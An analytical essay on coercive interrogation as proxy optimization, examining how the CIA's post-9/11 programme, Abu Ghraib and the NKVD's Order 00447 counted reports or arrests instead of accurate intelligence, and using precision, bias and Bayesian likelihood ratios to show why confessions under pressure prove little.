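# Coercive interrogation as proxy optimization: rewarding the number of claims obtained when the claims are unreliable

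## Coercive interrogation as a way of collecting information

Coercive interrogation, which includes torture, is the use of pain, fear, exhaustion or threats to make a person talk under questioning. Police forces have used it to get confessions, and armies and intelligence services have used it to find out what an enemy is planning. The best-documented modern attempt to gather intelligence this way is the programme the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran against suspected members of al-Qaida after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

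By the CIA's count, the most productive prisoner in that programme was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who described himself as the mastermind of the attacks. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the CIA issued 831 intelligence reports from his interrogations over three and a half years, nearly 15 percent of all its reporting from prisoners. In the same passage the committee noted, without giving a figure, that "a significant amount" of what the CIA had marked as important threat reporting later turned out to be fabricated.

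*The Interrogation of Khalid Shayk Muhammad* (2014), a chapter of the committee's report that also circulates separately, documents one of the fabrications from start to finish. In March 2003 a CIA officer misread a report from another prisoner, Majid Khan, and concluded that Mohammed had told Khan to contact African-American converts to Islam in the United States. Khan had not said this, and Mohammed denied it. After two days of coercion, Mohammed said he was ready to talk. He claimed that he had sent a man named Abu Issa al-Britani to Montana to recruit such converts because a preacher in London had bodyguards with families there. In June he withdrew the story and said he had told his interrogators what he thought they wanted to hear.

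On 22 March, anyone at the site could count the Montana story as new information. The correction came three months later from the same man who had told the story, so it too was only a prisoner's statement. A collector in this position can immediately count the statements he has obtained but may never learn which of them were true.

### The CIA programme and Abu Ghraib

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a document authorising the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. It did not mention interrogation. The agency took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in the spring of 2002, and on 1 August the Department of Justice approved ten coercive techniques for use on him, which the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques". Two contract psychologists, neither of whom had any experience as an interrogator, had drawn up the list from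 a course that prepares American military personnel for capture and mistreatment. The CIA also did not review its own past experience. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that the agency had told Congress in 1989 that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers".

The committee counted 119 prisoners, 39 of whom went through the "enhanced" techniques. Both figures are minimums because the CIA never compiled a full list and kept almost no detailed records at some sites. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the standard for detention in the president's authorisation. Most prisoners arrived early in the programme, including 53 in 2003. The CIA last used the techniques on 8 November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008. In January 2009 President Barack Obama formally closed the programme with an order that restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army's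 field manual.

Abu Ghraib, a prison that the US military ran in Iraq, held more than 7,000 prisoners at one point. In August 2003 the Pentagon sent the commander of the Guantanamo Bay detention camp to Iraq and encouraged the transfer of interrogation methods from the camp. That autumn soldiers at Abu Ghraib beat prisoners and threatened them with dogs, and photographs made the abuse public in the spring of 2004. Intelligence officers at the prison estimated that the vast majority of prisoners had no valuable information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What went wrong at Abu Ghraib*. Mohammed knew a great deal, and the CIA struggled to tell his knowledge from his inventions, whereas most prisoners at Abu Ghraib could have met a demand for intelligence only with gossip or guesses.

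Two official inquiries supply most of the evidence about the CIA. The CIA Office of Inspector General finished the first, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), on 7 May 2004, while the programme was still running. It covers September 2001 to October 2003 and draws on more than 100 interviews and 38,000 pages of documents. The Senate committee began the second in March 2009, approved it on 13 December 2012 and released a summary on 9 December 2014 (National Security Archive, *Torture Report Finally Released*, 2014). Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA material but did not themselves interview any CIA officials, and the agency disputed parts of the report. Major General George Fay led an Army investigation in 2004 into the role of intelligence personnel at Abu Ghraib.

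Torture is illegal, and the ban does not depend on whether torture produces accurate information. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* rules out war, political instability or any other emergency as a justification. The convention took effect for the United States in 1994, and a federal statute makes torture abroad a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by life in prison or death if the victim dies. The open questions in the official record are about information and incentives.

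### From source to consumer

Several people handle information from a prisoner before anyone acts on it. The standard terms for their roles come from *FM 2-22.3*, the U.S. Army's 2006 field manual on gathering intelligence from people. A source is a person who can provide information. A collector is someone trained and assigned to get it in order to answer commanders' questions. The collector writes a report, which analysts review and combine with other material. A consumer, meaning a commander or an official, then uses the result. The questions the collector asks the prisoner come from the consumer's needs. "Collector" can also refer to a whole team or agency that obtains information and is accountable to others for it.

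The CIA split the job of collecting information between interrogators and debriefers. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, an interrogator had passed a two-week course and could use the "enhanced" techniques to bring a prisoner from refusal to cooperation. A debriefer then obtained the intelligence by question and answer alone. The people who applied the pressure therefore worked towards compliance and left obtaining the intelligence largely to others. During Mohammed's first days at one site, no debriefer was present.

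The source knows what he remembers but not what his questioners already have on file. He can see which answers make the pressure stop, so he judges an answer by whether the questioner accepts it. On 21 March 2003, under threat of another session of the harshest technique, Mohammed gave way and said that maybe he had told Khan to see about contacting converts. The interrogators then called off the session.

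An interrogator can hear what a prisoner says and watch how he behaves, but cannot see the camps, plots and people he describes. The interrogator's superiors want results quickly. The CIA's deputy director for operations recalled saying that he wanted to know what Mohammed knew and "to know it fast". The CIA Office of Inspector General found that, as the programme went on, the measure of its success "increasingly became the intelligence obtained from the detainees".

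Analysts work from the text of the report and whatever else is in the files, and seldom see the interrogation. CIA analysts wrote questions for the interrogation teams and sometimes debriefed prisoners, but they took no part in the coercion. KPBS (2009) reported that many of the headquarters officials who studied the reports had never witnessed an interrogation. They also started with very little hard knowledge of what particular al-Qaida leaders knew, which, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General, led them to speculate about what a prisoner "should know". When he did not answer, headquarters assumed that he was holding back and recommended more coercion, although officials could not tell from a cable whether he was hiding the answer or did not know it.

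A senior official who reads an intelligence report sees only the finished text. Voters and colleagues judge the official by whether attacks happen, which is poor feedback on any single report. When a reported plot doesn't lead to an attack, the report may have stopped it, or the plot may never have existed. The inspector general listed several plots that prisoners had described, against targets including Heathrow Airport and American petrol stations, and found no evidence that any of them was imminent.

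### Claims, yield and precision

A claim is a single statement of fact that a collector obtains from a source, whether true or false. Yield is the number of claims obtained in a given period, or the number of reports that analysts and collectors build from them. Reports are a crude unit, since one may contain a dozen claims and another may repeat an old one, but they are easy to count. Even the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which was critical of the programme, used them. It found that seven of the 39 coerced prisoners "produced no intelligence", which, according to a note, means that the CIA issued no reports from those seven.

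Ground truth is what is actually the case, and someone has to establish it independently of the claim under judgement. Precision is the share of claims that are true:

precision = true claims ÷ all claims obtained

Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary questioning of a group of prisoners produces 100 claims, 70 of them true, and harsher questioning produces 200, 90 of them true. The harsher method doubles the yield and adds 20 true claims, which a defender could cite in good faith. But it also lowers precision from 70 to 45 percent and raises the number of false claims from 30 to 110. Whether the consumer is better off depends on how much harm the false claims do, and the harm can be serious. In early March 2003, Mohammed invented information about a man he described as the protector of his children, and the CIA captured and detained two innocent people as a result.

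Calculating precision requires ground truth for at least a fair sample of claims, and the CIA never carried out a comprehensive analysis of that sort. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA reportedly declined to closely evaluate harsh interrogations* cites officials who said the inspector general's review described the volume of the reports but did not assess their quality. The inspector general had also found that the agency could not determine with any certainty everything a prisoner knew. Ground truth is therefore missing both for what prisoners say and for what they know but do not say.

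### Errors that lean one way

Low precision would be a smaller problem if the errors were random. If 25 prisoners had seen the same training camp of 40 men, each might give an honest but poor estimate of its size, typically off by about 10 in either direction. The high and low guesses would largely cancel. Their average would typically be off by only about 2, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates.

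Now suppose the questioners believe that the camp held 80, and keep up the pressure until the answers come closer to that. If this pushes every estimate up by 30, the average settles near 70 and stays there however many more prisoners the collectors question. In general, for *n* independent estimates that share a lean *b* and have random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is

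*b*² + σ²/*n*

Adding sources shrinks the second term but not the first, so the answers cluster more convincingly around the wrong number. Claims are systematically unreliable when their errors lean in the same direction, and in coercive interrogation one obvious direction is towards what the questioner expects. Time quoted a warning from the Army's own manual, *Human Intelligence Collector Operations*, that torture "can induce the source to say what he thinks" the questioner wants to hear. In the Montana case, the expectation came from a misreading, and the source confessed to it with supporting detail.

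This bias also weakens a safeguard. The CIA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency frequently used one prisoner's information, along with other sources, to vet another's. This works well when the accounts conflict. In May and June 2003, two other prisoners contradicted Mohammed's account of a plot against Heathrow Airport, and his questioners could confront him with the difference. Agreement is harder to interpret, since two frightened men may tell matching stories because they faced the same questions from the same analysts.

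Prisoners also lie to protect people and plans, and CIA officers had good reason to think Mohammed did. Those lies don't offset the claims that prisoners eagerly invent, because the lies keep true claims out of the record while the inventions add false ones. Staff at the detention site noticed that he seemed more likely to be accurate when he believed they could check his answers against emails or other people. If they were right, the claims that were checked were probably more accurate than the rest, and a count of confirmed claims would make his claims as a whole look more reliable than they were.

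### Counting as a substitute for knowing

An organisation that cannot measure precision in time to act on it will tend to manage by a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Yield, the number of claims obtained, is an obvious proxy for knowledge of the enemy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people have a reason to push a number up, it becomes a worse guide to the thing it stood for.

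The number of calls each employee at a telephone helpline finishes in an hour is a reasonable sign of how much help callers are getting, as long as nobody pays much attention to that number. If the manager ties a bonus to it, employees will start cutting calls short. Callers with unsolved problems ring back, and the second call also counts, so bad service now raises the score.

A false claim can similarly prolong an interrogation by giving the questioners something new to ask about. Mohammed brought a man named Jaffar al-Tayyar into one supposed plot after another. A debriefer remarked in an email that Mohammed had al-Tayyar working with Khan that day and with "the London crowd" the day before. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, when the interrogators pressed Mohammed about inconsistencies, he said that they had forced him to make up stories about al-Tayyar. A day earlier,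 staff at the site had already referred to the "all-purpose" al-Tayyar, who had a new role in every story. The questioning about him continued despite their doubts, because the interrogators then asked about the inconsistencies.

Proxy optimization means raising the proxy by methods that do not serve the goal, or that damage it. Finding better-informed sources also raises yield, but it serves the goal. An interrogator can optimize the proxy in good faith. One who believes that a silent prisoner is hiding something will press until the prisoner talks, and yield rises whether or not the belief was correct.

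## What was counted as success

The number of reports can distort an organisation's work only if the people in charge pay attention to it. The evidence that they did ranges from a soldier's newspaper interview to CIA briefings for the White House, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Some of it also points to measures of success that had little to do with the number of reports.

### Pressure for numbers at Abu Ghraib

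Specialist David Monath, a reservist whom the Army sent to Abu Ghraib as an intelligence analyst in September 2003, told The Christian Science Monitor the following June, "It was all about numbers." He said he and his colleagues had to send out more intelligence documents "whether they were finished or not". According to Monath, Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the military intelligence brigade at the prison, woke officers in the middle of the night to get information and ordered analysts to send out rough interrogation notes without corroboration. Monath and others also blamed Pappas's superiors, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez and his intelligence chief, Major General Barbara Fast.

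Sending out raw notes skips the analysts' check and increases the number of documents sent, because nobody takes the time to compare one prisoner's story with another's. Monath said the analysts resisted the pressure by holding reports in editing until someone could vet them. Those analysts would have looked slow if judged by the number of documents they sent.

Monath was speaking in a press interview, not under oath, and had an obvious reason to present himself and his colleagues as the people who resisted. He also didn't say how many reports Pappas wanted. The Army did take at least one step meant to improve the quality of information. In October, a team from Guantanamo began pairing interrogators with analysts.

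The statements that Army investigators collected in 2004 support Monath's account of the pressure but not of the numbers. In the U.S. Army's *Fay Report Annex* (2004), a military intelligence major described "an extraordinary amount of pressure from the chain of command to get results". The major also said that soldiers would raid a house and take everyone in it, and that the Army then refused to let anyone go for fear of releasing the wrong man. In an interview in the same annex, General Fast agreed that interrogators were under pressure to perform but did not believe that anyone had pressed them to exceed their authority. Since Monath had named her as one source of the pressure, her admission that it existed deserves more weight than her belief about its limits.

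"Results" might have meant one good lead on a bomb-maker. General Fay's main report, which the Army released in August 2004, comes closer to Monath's complaint about raw notes. Fay wrote that interrogators and analysts were pressured to report any and all information quickly, in non-standard forms such as interrogators' notes instead of proper intelligence reports. None of these accounts establishes that anyone at the prison had a quota, but they are consistent with commanders wanting more reports sooner and accepting worse ones.

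### The CIA's tally

According to the CIA Office of the Inspector General, managers at first judged the effort by whether it got terrorists off the streets, which capturing them achieved regardless of what they said. Once the agency held people who knew more, managers shifted towards judging the effort by the intelligence obtained.

The inspector general reported that between 11 September 2001 and the end of April 2003, the CIA produced over 3,000 intelligence reports from prisoners, most of them from the men the agency classed as "high value". The figure appears in a chapter on effectiveness, just after a statement that there was "no doubt" the programme as a whole had been effective. The inspector general was more careful about the coercive techniques and called measuring their effect "a more subjective process".

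This is better evidence than a newspaper interview because it comes from the agency's own watchdog, who had questioned the director and other senior managers. But "intelligence obtained" can refer to the value of the intelligence as well as its volume. The passage also describes how managers judged the programme, rather than a target that an individual officer had to meet.

Another measure was how often analysts used the material. The review included an estimate that reporting from prisoners went into every counterterrorism article the agency wrote for the most senior policymakers. Heavy use shows that analysts valued the reports or had few other sources. A false claim does more harm when senior policymakers read it than when it sits in a file, but this measure counts it as a greater success.

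The interrogators at the site sometimes used a different standard. In July 2002 the team holding Abu Zubaydah wrote that it assumed the aim was "a high degree of confidence" that he was not holding back information about threats to the United States. By that standard, a week in which he said nothing new could be a success if it convinced the team that he had nothing left to say. The same week would be a failure if success were measured by the number of reports, and headquarters tended to interpret a prisoner's silence as concealment.

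By 2006 the number of intelligence reports had become part of the CIA's case to Congress. When Senator Evan Bayh asked the agency's director, Michael Hayden, about 9,000 reports, Hayden replied, "Over 8000, sir." Bayh assumed they had come from only about thirty people, but Hayden said they had come from all 96 prisoners. In April 2007 he told another senator that all 97 had contributed.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found from CIA records that 34 percent of the 119 known CIA prisoners had produced no intelligence reports and that nearly 70 percent had produced fewer than 15. Twenty-five prisoners accounted for 89 percent of the reporting. Five accounted for more than 40 percent, and the CIA had not used its "enhanced" techniques on two of those five.

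The committee counted 5,874 reports that each relied on a single prisoner. If the 89 percent applies to that total, the 25 most productive men averaged about 210 reports each and the other 94 about seven. A large total can therefore be very weak evidence of what happened when the CIA questioned a typical prisoner, whether or not it coerced him.

Some reports recorded that a prisoner did not know something. The committee left out reports that combined several prisoners' answers. According to the committee, one common kind came about when the CIA showed a photograph to every prisoner at a site and then issued a report whether or not anyone recognised the face. Between January and April 2006, information from Hambali, an Indonesian militant leader, went into three reports. Two recorded that he had not recognised certain men held at Guantanamo Bay, and the third recorded that he knew of no plot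 to attack a world sporting event.

Answers like these can be true and useful, since an analyst may need to know that two men never met. But a total doesn't distinguish them from warnings of an attack. The omitted reports may account for part of the gap between the committee's 5,874 and Hayden's 8,000.

### Abu Zubaydah before and after

Abu Zubaydah's interrogation looks like a natural test of whether coercion produced more intelligence reports. Hayden told the Senate committee in 2007 that Abu Zubaydah had "shut down" by June 2002 and that his interrogators were no longer making significant progress. The CIA began using the "enhanced" techniques on him in August 2002. If they worked, the number of reports should have gone up.

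The inspector general compared the number of reports from Abu Zubaydah before the techniques were used with the number issued between the end of waterboarding, the harshest technique, in August 2002 and 30 April 2003. He referred to Abu Zubaydah's "increased production". CIA censors blacked out both numbers. He wrote that it was impossible to say definitively whether waterboarding or some other factor, such as the length of detention, had caused the increase.

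The Senate committee chose different dates and found a slight fall.

| Period | What happened | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2002 | Hospital treatment, then questioning; FBI agents took part | 95 |
| 18 June to 4 August 2002 | Isolation, with no questions | Not given |
| August and September 2002 | The "enhanced" techniques for about three weeks, then further questioning | 91 |
| End of waterboarding to 30 April 2003 | About eight months of later questioning | Censored |

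The inspector general's comparison favours the later period because it is much longer. If Abu Zubaydah had generated a steady 1.5 reports on every day the CIA was willing to question him, there would have been about 120 reports between his capture in late March and the start of his isolation on 18 June. There would have been about 360 between the beginning of September and the end of April. The total would have tripled with no change in the prisoner or the questioning. The daily rate may also have risen, but nobody outside the government can tell because the real figures are secret.

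The committee's comparison is fairer, since both periods last 61 days, but its result depends on when the second period starts. The first period produced 95 reports, or 1.56 a day. The second produced 91, but questioning resumed only on 4 August. Counting from that date leaves 58 days and a rate of 1.57 a day, so the fall disappears. It is also reasonable to count the 47 days of isolation as part of the coercive phase, because the CIA imposed them. The rate from 18 June to the end of September is then about 0.9 a day.

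| How the days are counted | Reports per day |
|---|---|
| April and May | 1.56 |
| August and September, whole months | 1.49 |
| From 4 August, when questioning resumed | 1.57 |
| From 18 June, when isolation began | 0.87 |

Even a perfect choice of dates would leave the cause unclear, because the August and September total mixes days of coercion with the ordinary questioning that followed. Defenders of the techniques can argue that coercion made the later conversations possible, while critics can reply that a man who had gone 47 days without being questioned would have had plenty to say anyway.

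Prisoners probably give up the easy facts first. Many of those facts were already on file by August and September, so nearly matching the early total in those months might count in the CIA's favour. But Abu Zubaydah was on life support for part of the first period and could not speak. He communicated in writing, mainly with FBI agents, and the period still produced 95 reports. I know of no sound way to measure either effect.

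The count of 95 reports in two months at least makes it hard to say that the detainee had shut down. According to the committee, the interrogators recommended in early June that he be isolated for several weeks, partly to keep him off balance and partly so that the team could take a break and attend to personal matters. He produced nothing during those weeks because nobody questioned him.

The two periods produced 186 reports, but neither the inspector general nor the committee gave an accuracy rate for them. The committee compared what the reports covered and found that Abu Zubaydah gave the same kinds of information about al-Qaida's leaders, training, plans and tactics before, during and after the techniques. The CIA had justified the techniques as a way to learn about the next attack on the United States and the people in the country who would carry it out. Abu Zubaydah never supplied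 that information, and he may not have had it.

The result changes again if the intelligence is judged by its importance. When the CIA listed its key intelligence from Abu Zubaydah in February 2008, it chose three items, all of which FBI interrogators had obtained in April and May 2002. By that standard the first period was clearly more successful, although the two periods produced almost the same number of reports. But the Republican minority on the Senate committee argued, according to Good Morning America, that the "breadth" of what he revealed under the techniques, and its effect on later intelligence work, showed that the programme was effective.

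*CIA's enhanced interrogation techniques 'brutal' and 'ineffective'* (Scuiletti, 2014) reproduces an assessment, from the committee's report, of the information given by another prisoner, Ramzi bin al-Shibh. Much of what he said about the September 11 attacks was speculative, and many of the details had appeared in the press before his capture. In the few cases where his information was both new and plausible, the assessors could neither confirm nor refute it. They also found that the overall quality of his reporting had declined steadily since 2003. So it was possible to grade a prisoner's information, at least roughly, on more than volume, whereas a tally would have counted details already in the press the same as new ones.

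### The seven who produced no reports

Critics of the programme often point out that the CIA issued no reports from seven of the 39 prisoners it coerced. This disproves Hayden's statement that every prisoner had contributed. It also shows that the techniques did not reliably produce any reports, true or false.

Of the 39 prisoners who went through the techniques, seven, or 18 percent, produced nothing. If 34 percent of all 119 prisoners produced nothing, that is about 40 people, which leaves about 33 of the 80 who did not go through the techniques, or 41 percent. On this crude comparison the coerced prisoners did better, so the figures do not show that coercion lowered yield. The coerced prisoners also did better on the committee's other threshold, since 40 percent of them produced fewer than 15 reports, against nearly 70 percent of all prisoners.

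The most likely explanation is selection. The CIA mostly used the techniques on people it believed were important and were withholding something, while some of the others should never have been in its custody. People chosen for what they know will produce more reports under almost any form of questioning. Neither side can learn much about the effect of coercion from the seven.

Getting no intelligence is harder to explain away than getting less than hoped. The CIA used the techniques extensively on its last prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, and got no intelligence from him. In response, its own review rightly called for a study of which techniques worked, and also recommended that interrogators make more use of building rapport, although by then the programme was almost over.

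### Plots and captures

The CIA's briefings to the White House mostly relied on measures other than the volume of claims, which suggests that volume was not the only measure of success. According to the Senate committee, the agency told the White House, Congress and the Department of Justice that the best measure of the techniques was the specific plots they had thwarted and the specific terrorists they had helped to capture. In December 2004 it sent the national security adviser 11 examples of important intelligence, nine of which referred to plots or captures.

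A briefing for President Bush in November 2007 warned that "reporting statistics alone will not provide a fair and accurate measure" of the techniques' effectiveness. The CIA then offered eight examples, seven of them about plots or captures. The briefing is the best evidence that the agency did not confuse the number of reports with success.

The agency's defenders have since argued in the same way, by pointing to what the information led to. Scuiletti quoted an article by six former CIA directors and deputy directors, who based their case on a chain of arrests from Abu Zubaydah to Mohammed and then to a cell of 17 people in Southeast Asia.

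Foiled plots and captures are closer than reports to what the public wanted from the programme. A prisoner who invents a plot can immediately add to the number of reports, but his invention can't easily lead to the arrest of a real conspirator. But a list of successes also has two weaknesses as a measure.

One weakness of a list of successes is that someone has to decide which piece of information led to an arrest. Several sources usually contribute, and the agency that compiles the list can credit its own prisoner. The Senate committee rejected the CIA's account of 20 such successes, and the CIA stands by much of it. The other weakness is that the list leaves out the failures. Eleven good examples among several thousand reports are compatible with a precision of 90 percent or of 10 percent, and they don't show how many officers spent their time on invented plots.

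The December 2004 memo told the national security adviser that there was "no way to conduct" an independent study of the techniques, but assured her in the same passage that they worked. Replying to the Senate committee years later, the CIA (2013) conceded that it had never carried out such a study. It also admitted a conflict of interest, because contractors who had helped design the techniques and used them on prisoners had also helped judge whether they worked. It still maintained that the programme had produced unique intelligence.

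The agency did not drop the numbers either. The objection in the briefing for Bush was to statistics "alone", and the CIA had repeatedly told officials that the techniques brought in "a high volume of critical intelligence". Hayden had twice cited the figure of 8,000 to senators in the preceding 14 months. I think the CIA moved between measures depending on the audience and the question. Managers followed the flow of reports, interrogators tried to establish whether a prisoner was still hiding something, and senior officials heard about plots, but none of these measured precision.

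### An explicit quota: NKVD Order 00447

In the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, by comparison, superiors did put numbers in writing. On 30 July 1937 its chief, Nikolai Yezhov, signed Order 00447 against former kulaks (peasants the state had classed as rich), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The order set two figures for each region, the number of people to shoot and the number to imprison for eight to ten years. The figures totaled roughly a quarter of a million people, more than 70,000 of whom were to be shot.

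The figures began as estimates from the regions. Early in July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had given regional leaders five days to report how many such people they had. Moscow then adjusted the replies, often to round numbers. Local police chiefs needed permission to exceed their figures, and many asked for it. Omsk, in western Siberia, started with a limit of 1,000 executions. By mid-August its police chief had arrested more than 5,000 people in that category and wanted the limit raised to 8,000. Stalin approved the increase in a handwritten note.

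Yezhov had planned for the operation to last four months, but it continued until November 1938. By then, three-man panels had sentenced about 767,000 people, about 387,000 of them to death.

Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives disagree about who drove the numbers up. J. Arch Getty, in *Excesses Are Not Permitted* (2002), stressed that the figures were formally ceilings and that regional leaders pushed to raise them. Oleg Khlevniuk, in *The History of the Gulag* (2004), put more weight on direction from Stalin. On either view, a local officer who fell well short of the figure could seem sympathetic to the enemy, so a ceiling could work as a target.

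The system used confessions mainly as paperwork. The order called for quick, simplified investigations that would also expose each prisoner's criminal connections, so one confession could close a case and supply names for the next arrests. The panels sentenced prisoners in their absence, usually based on a short summary. Alexander Vatlin's *Agents of Terror* (2016), a study of the police in one district near Moscow, describes officers who made up cases and forced prisoners to sign the confessions.

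The NKVD's quotas counted people, so each arrest brought an officer closer to the quota whether the confession was true, false or written by the officer. The CIA and the Army counted reports of what prisoners said. They had no known quota, and they wanted the reports to be true. A false confession in Omsk still served the police's purpose, whereas Mohammed's story about recruits in Montana sent the CIA looking for people who did not exist, though it could still add to the number of reports.

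## What a statement made under pressure proves

The NKVD could close a case with a confession whether or not it was true, but a CIA analyst reading a prisoner's statement had to decide how far to believe it. A confident tone and a lot of detail were not enough to judge it by. The analyst also needed to know how often people with no information would say similar things under the same treatment.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

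Suppose that under a certain kind of questioning, half of the prisoners who know of a planned attack will describe it, and one in twenty of those who know of none will invent one. A prisoner who knows of an attack is then ten times as likely to describe one as a prisoner who doesn't, so the description has a likelihood ratio of 10. Psychologists who study confessions call this ratio diagnosticity, and calculate it by dividing the share of guilty people who confess by the share of innocent people who confess.

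Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the effect that a statement should have on a belief. It is simplest in odds. A 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because for every case in which the claim is true there are four in which it is false. The rule is

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

If the odds were 1 to 4 before the prisoner spoke and the likelihood ratio is 10, the odds afterwards are 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent.

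Decades before the interrogation programme, the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* explained the same equation to intelligence analysts. Another CIA article, *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, proposed testing the rule on past crises such as Pearl Harbor, using only the evidence that analysts had before the outcome.

Suppose the pressure is so great that people who know nothing are as likely to describe an attack as people who know of one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them. The description may still be true, but the analyst has no more reason to believe it than before the prisoner spoke. If 20 prisoners in 100 know of an attack and all 100 describe one, 20 of the descriptions are true, but the analyst can't identify them any better than by picking prisoners at random.

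### One hundred people, questioned twice

The following figures are invented. An interrogator holds 100 people, 20 of whom have the information he wants. Mild questioning draws a true claim from half of those 20 and a false one from 5 percent of the other 80. Strong pressure raises these rates to 80 and 40 percent.

| | Mild questioning | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 16 |
| False claims | 4 | 32 |
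| Yield | 14 | 48 |
| Precision | 71% | 33% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |

Strong pressure more than triples the number of claims, from 14 to 48, so a manager who sees only that number will prefer it. Of the 34 extra claims, 6 are true and 28 are false. Those 6 could be worth having if someone can check every claim with little effort. If a team of investigators needs a week to check each claim, it will take them 48 weeks to find 16 true claims, compared with 14 weeks to find 10 after mild questioning.

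The example assumes, in coercion's favor, that people who have the information either give it or keep quiet. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had plenty of information and also made things up. If some of the 20 did the same, precision would be lower still.

A prisoner who stays silent through harsh treatment is also more likely to know nothing than one who stays silent under mild questioning. Under strong pressure, 52 people make no claim, and 48 of them have nothing to tell. CIA headquarters tended to draw the opposite conclusion from silence and recommend more coercion.

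The table does not show how unreliable the additional claims are when a collector starts with mild questioning and uses strong pressure only on the people who made no claim. He will be pressing 86 people, only 10 of whom know anything, because many of the people with knowledge have already made claims under mild questioning. If the same rates apply to these 86, he gets about 38 more claims, 8 of them true, which is a precision of 21 percent.

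### How many of them know anything

The base rate is the share of people questioned who have the information. Changing it leaves the two likelihood ratios at 10 and 2 but greatly affects precision.

| People who know, out of 100 | Yield, mild | Precision, mild | Yield, strong | Precision, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 34% | 42 | 10% |
| 20 | 14 | 71% | 48 | 33% |
| 50 | 28 | 91% | 60 | 67% |
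| 90 | 46 | 99% | 76 | 95% |

When the number of people who know something falls from 20 to 5, strong pressure produces 4 true claims instead of 16, but the total number of claims only drops from 48 to 42. A commander who watches that total would barely notice that his soldiers had arrested the wrong people. Intelligence officers at Abu Ghraib thought the vast majority of prisoners had nothing valuable to tell, so the top row is probably the closest match to conditions there.

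The bottom row shows the conditions most favourable to coercion. If 90 of the 100 people have the information, strong pressure adds about 30 claims, 27 of them true. Defenders of the CIA programme can fairly reply to the Abu Ghraib comparison that the agency mostly kept its harshest techniques for people it had good reason to think were important. That reply depends on the agency choosing the right people, and it did not always do so even when deciding whom to detain.

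Researchers who study police questioning are similarly concerned with who gets questioned. In *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) recommended that police be required to show evidence-based suspicion before they start an interrogation that presumes guilt. Such a rule makes confessions more trustworthy even if interrogators keep using the same tactics, because fewer innocent people are interrogated.

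### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

In the mild version of the example, only 5 percent of ignorant people make a false claim, but 4 of the 14 claims are false, or 29 percent. With 5 knowledgeable people instead of 20, about two thirds are false. Concluding that only 5 percent of the claims are false is the mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy when it concerns evidence of guilt. Someone treats the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent as the probability that the suspect is innocent.

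The Michigan law article *Proposal to Reverse the View of a Confession* applies the point to George Allen, who was convicted in 1983 of raping and murdering Mary Bell. Only his confession connected him to the crime. Even if innocent people very rarely confess, a confession can leave a great deal of doubt when there is no other evidence, because the odds that the suspect was guilty were so low before he confessed.

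The article proposes using a confession only to support other solid evidence. It starts from the maxim that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person, which requires odds of guilt of at least 10 to 1. It concludes that a confession can raise the odds that far only if the other evidence already makes guilt more likely than not, at 51 percent. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of just under 10 for a confession. If coercion had reduced the ratio to 2, the other evidence would have to put the probability of guilt at 83 percent for the confession to raise the odds to 10 to 1.

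Courts have a partial answer to the confusion. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that forensic experts are usually advised to report a likelihood ratio and not a probability of guilt, because the probability of guilt also depends on evidence outside their expertise. An interrogator is in a similar position. He may know something about how prisoners behave under his questioning, but the files that show whether this prisoner was ever near the plot are at headquarters.

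### When a confession points towards innocence

If a likelihood ratio can fall to 1, it can also fall below 1. The British science writer Robert Matthews gave the name "interrogator's fallacy" to the assumption that a confession can never make guilt less likely. The mathematician Ian Stewart set out the argument for a wider audience (Stewart (1996), in *The Interrogator’s Fallacy*). Let *p* be the probability of guilt before the confession, and let *r* be the probability that an innocent person confesses divided by the probability that a guilty one does, so that *r* is the likelihood ratio turned upside down. The probability of guilt after the confession is

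*p* ÷ [*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)]

When *r* is 1, the denominator is 1 and the result is *p*, so the confession makes no difference. When *r* is greater than 1, meaning innocent people are more likely to confess than guilty ones, the result is smaller than *p*, so the confession lowers the probability of guilt. For example, if the probability of guilt was 50 percent before the confession, and 40 percent of innocent people but 20 percent of guilty people would confess, *r* is 2 and the probability of guilt falls to 33 percent.

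Stewart thought this could happen in terrorism cases. Suggestible and compliant people confess more readily, and a hardened terrorist who has trained to resist questioning is usually neither. He thought it plausible that something like this lay behind several terrorism convictions that British courts had overturned. His argument shows that the reversal is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody has measured the two rates among terrorists.

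Carmen de Macedo (2008), in *Guilt by Statistical Association*, objected in The Journal of Philosophy that Matthews and Stewart had left out the fact of the interrogation itself. Police do not choose people to question at random, and unless they are very incompetent they choose guilty people more often than innocent ones. In the counterexample, a man called John has a 75 percent chance of being guilty, which is odds of 3 to 1. The police are nine times as likely to interrogate a guilty person as an innocent one, and 40 percent of guilty people confess against 60 percent of innocent people. The calculation is

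3 × 9 × ⅔ = 18

Odds of 18 to 1 are a probability of about 95 percent. John is now more likely to be guilty, although innocent people confess more often than guilty ones.

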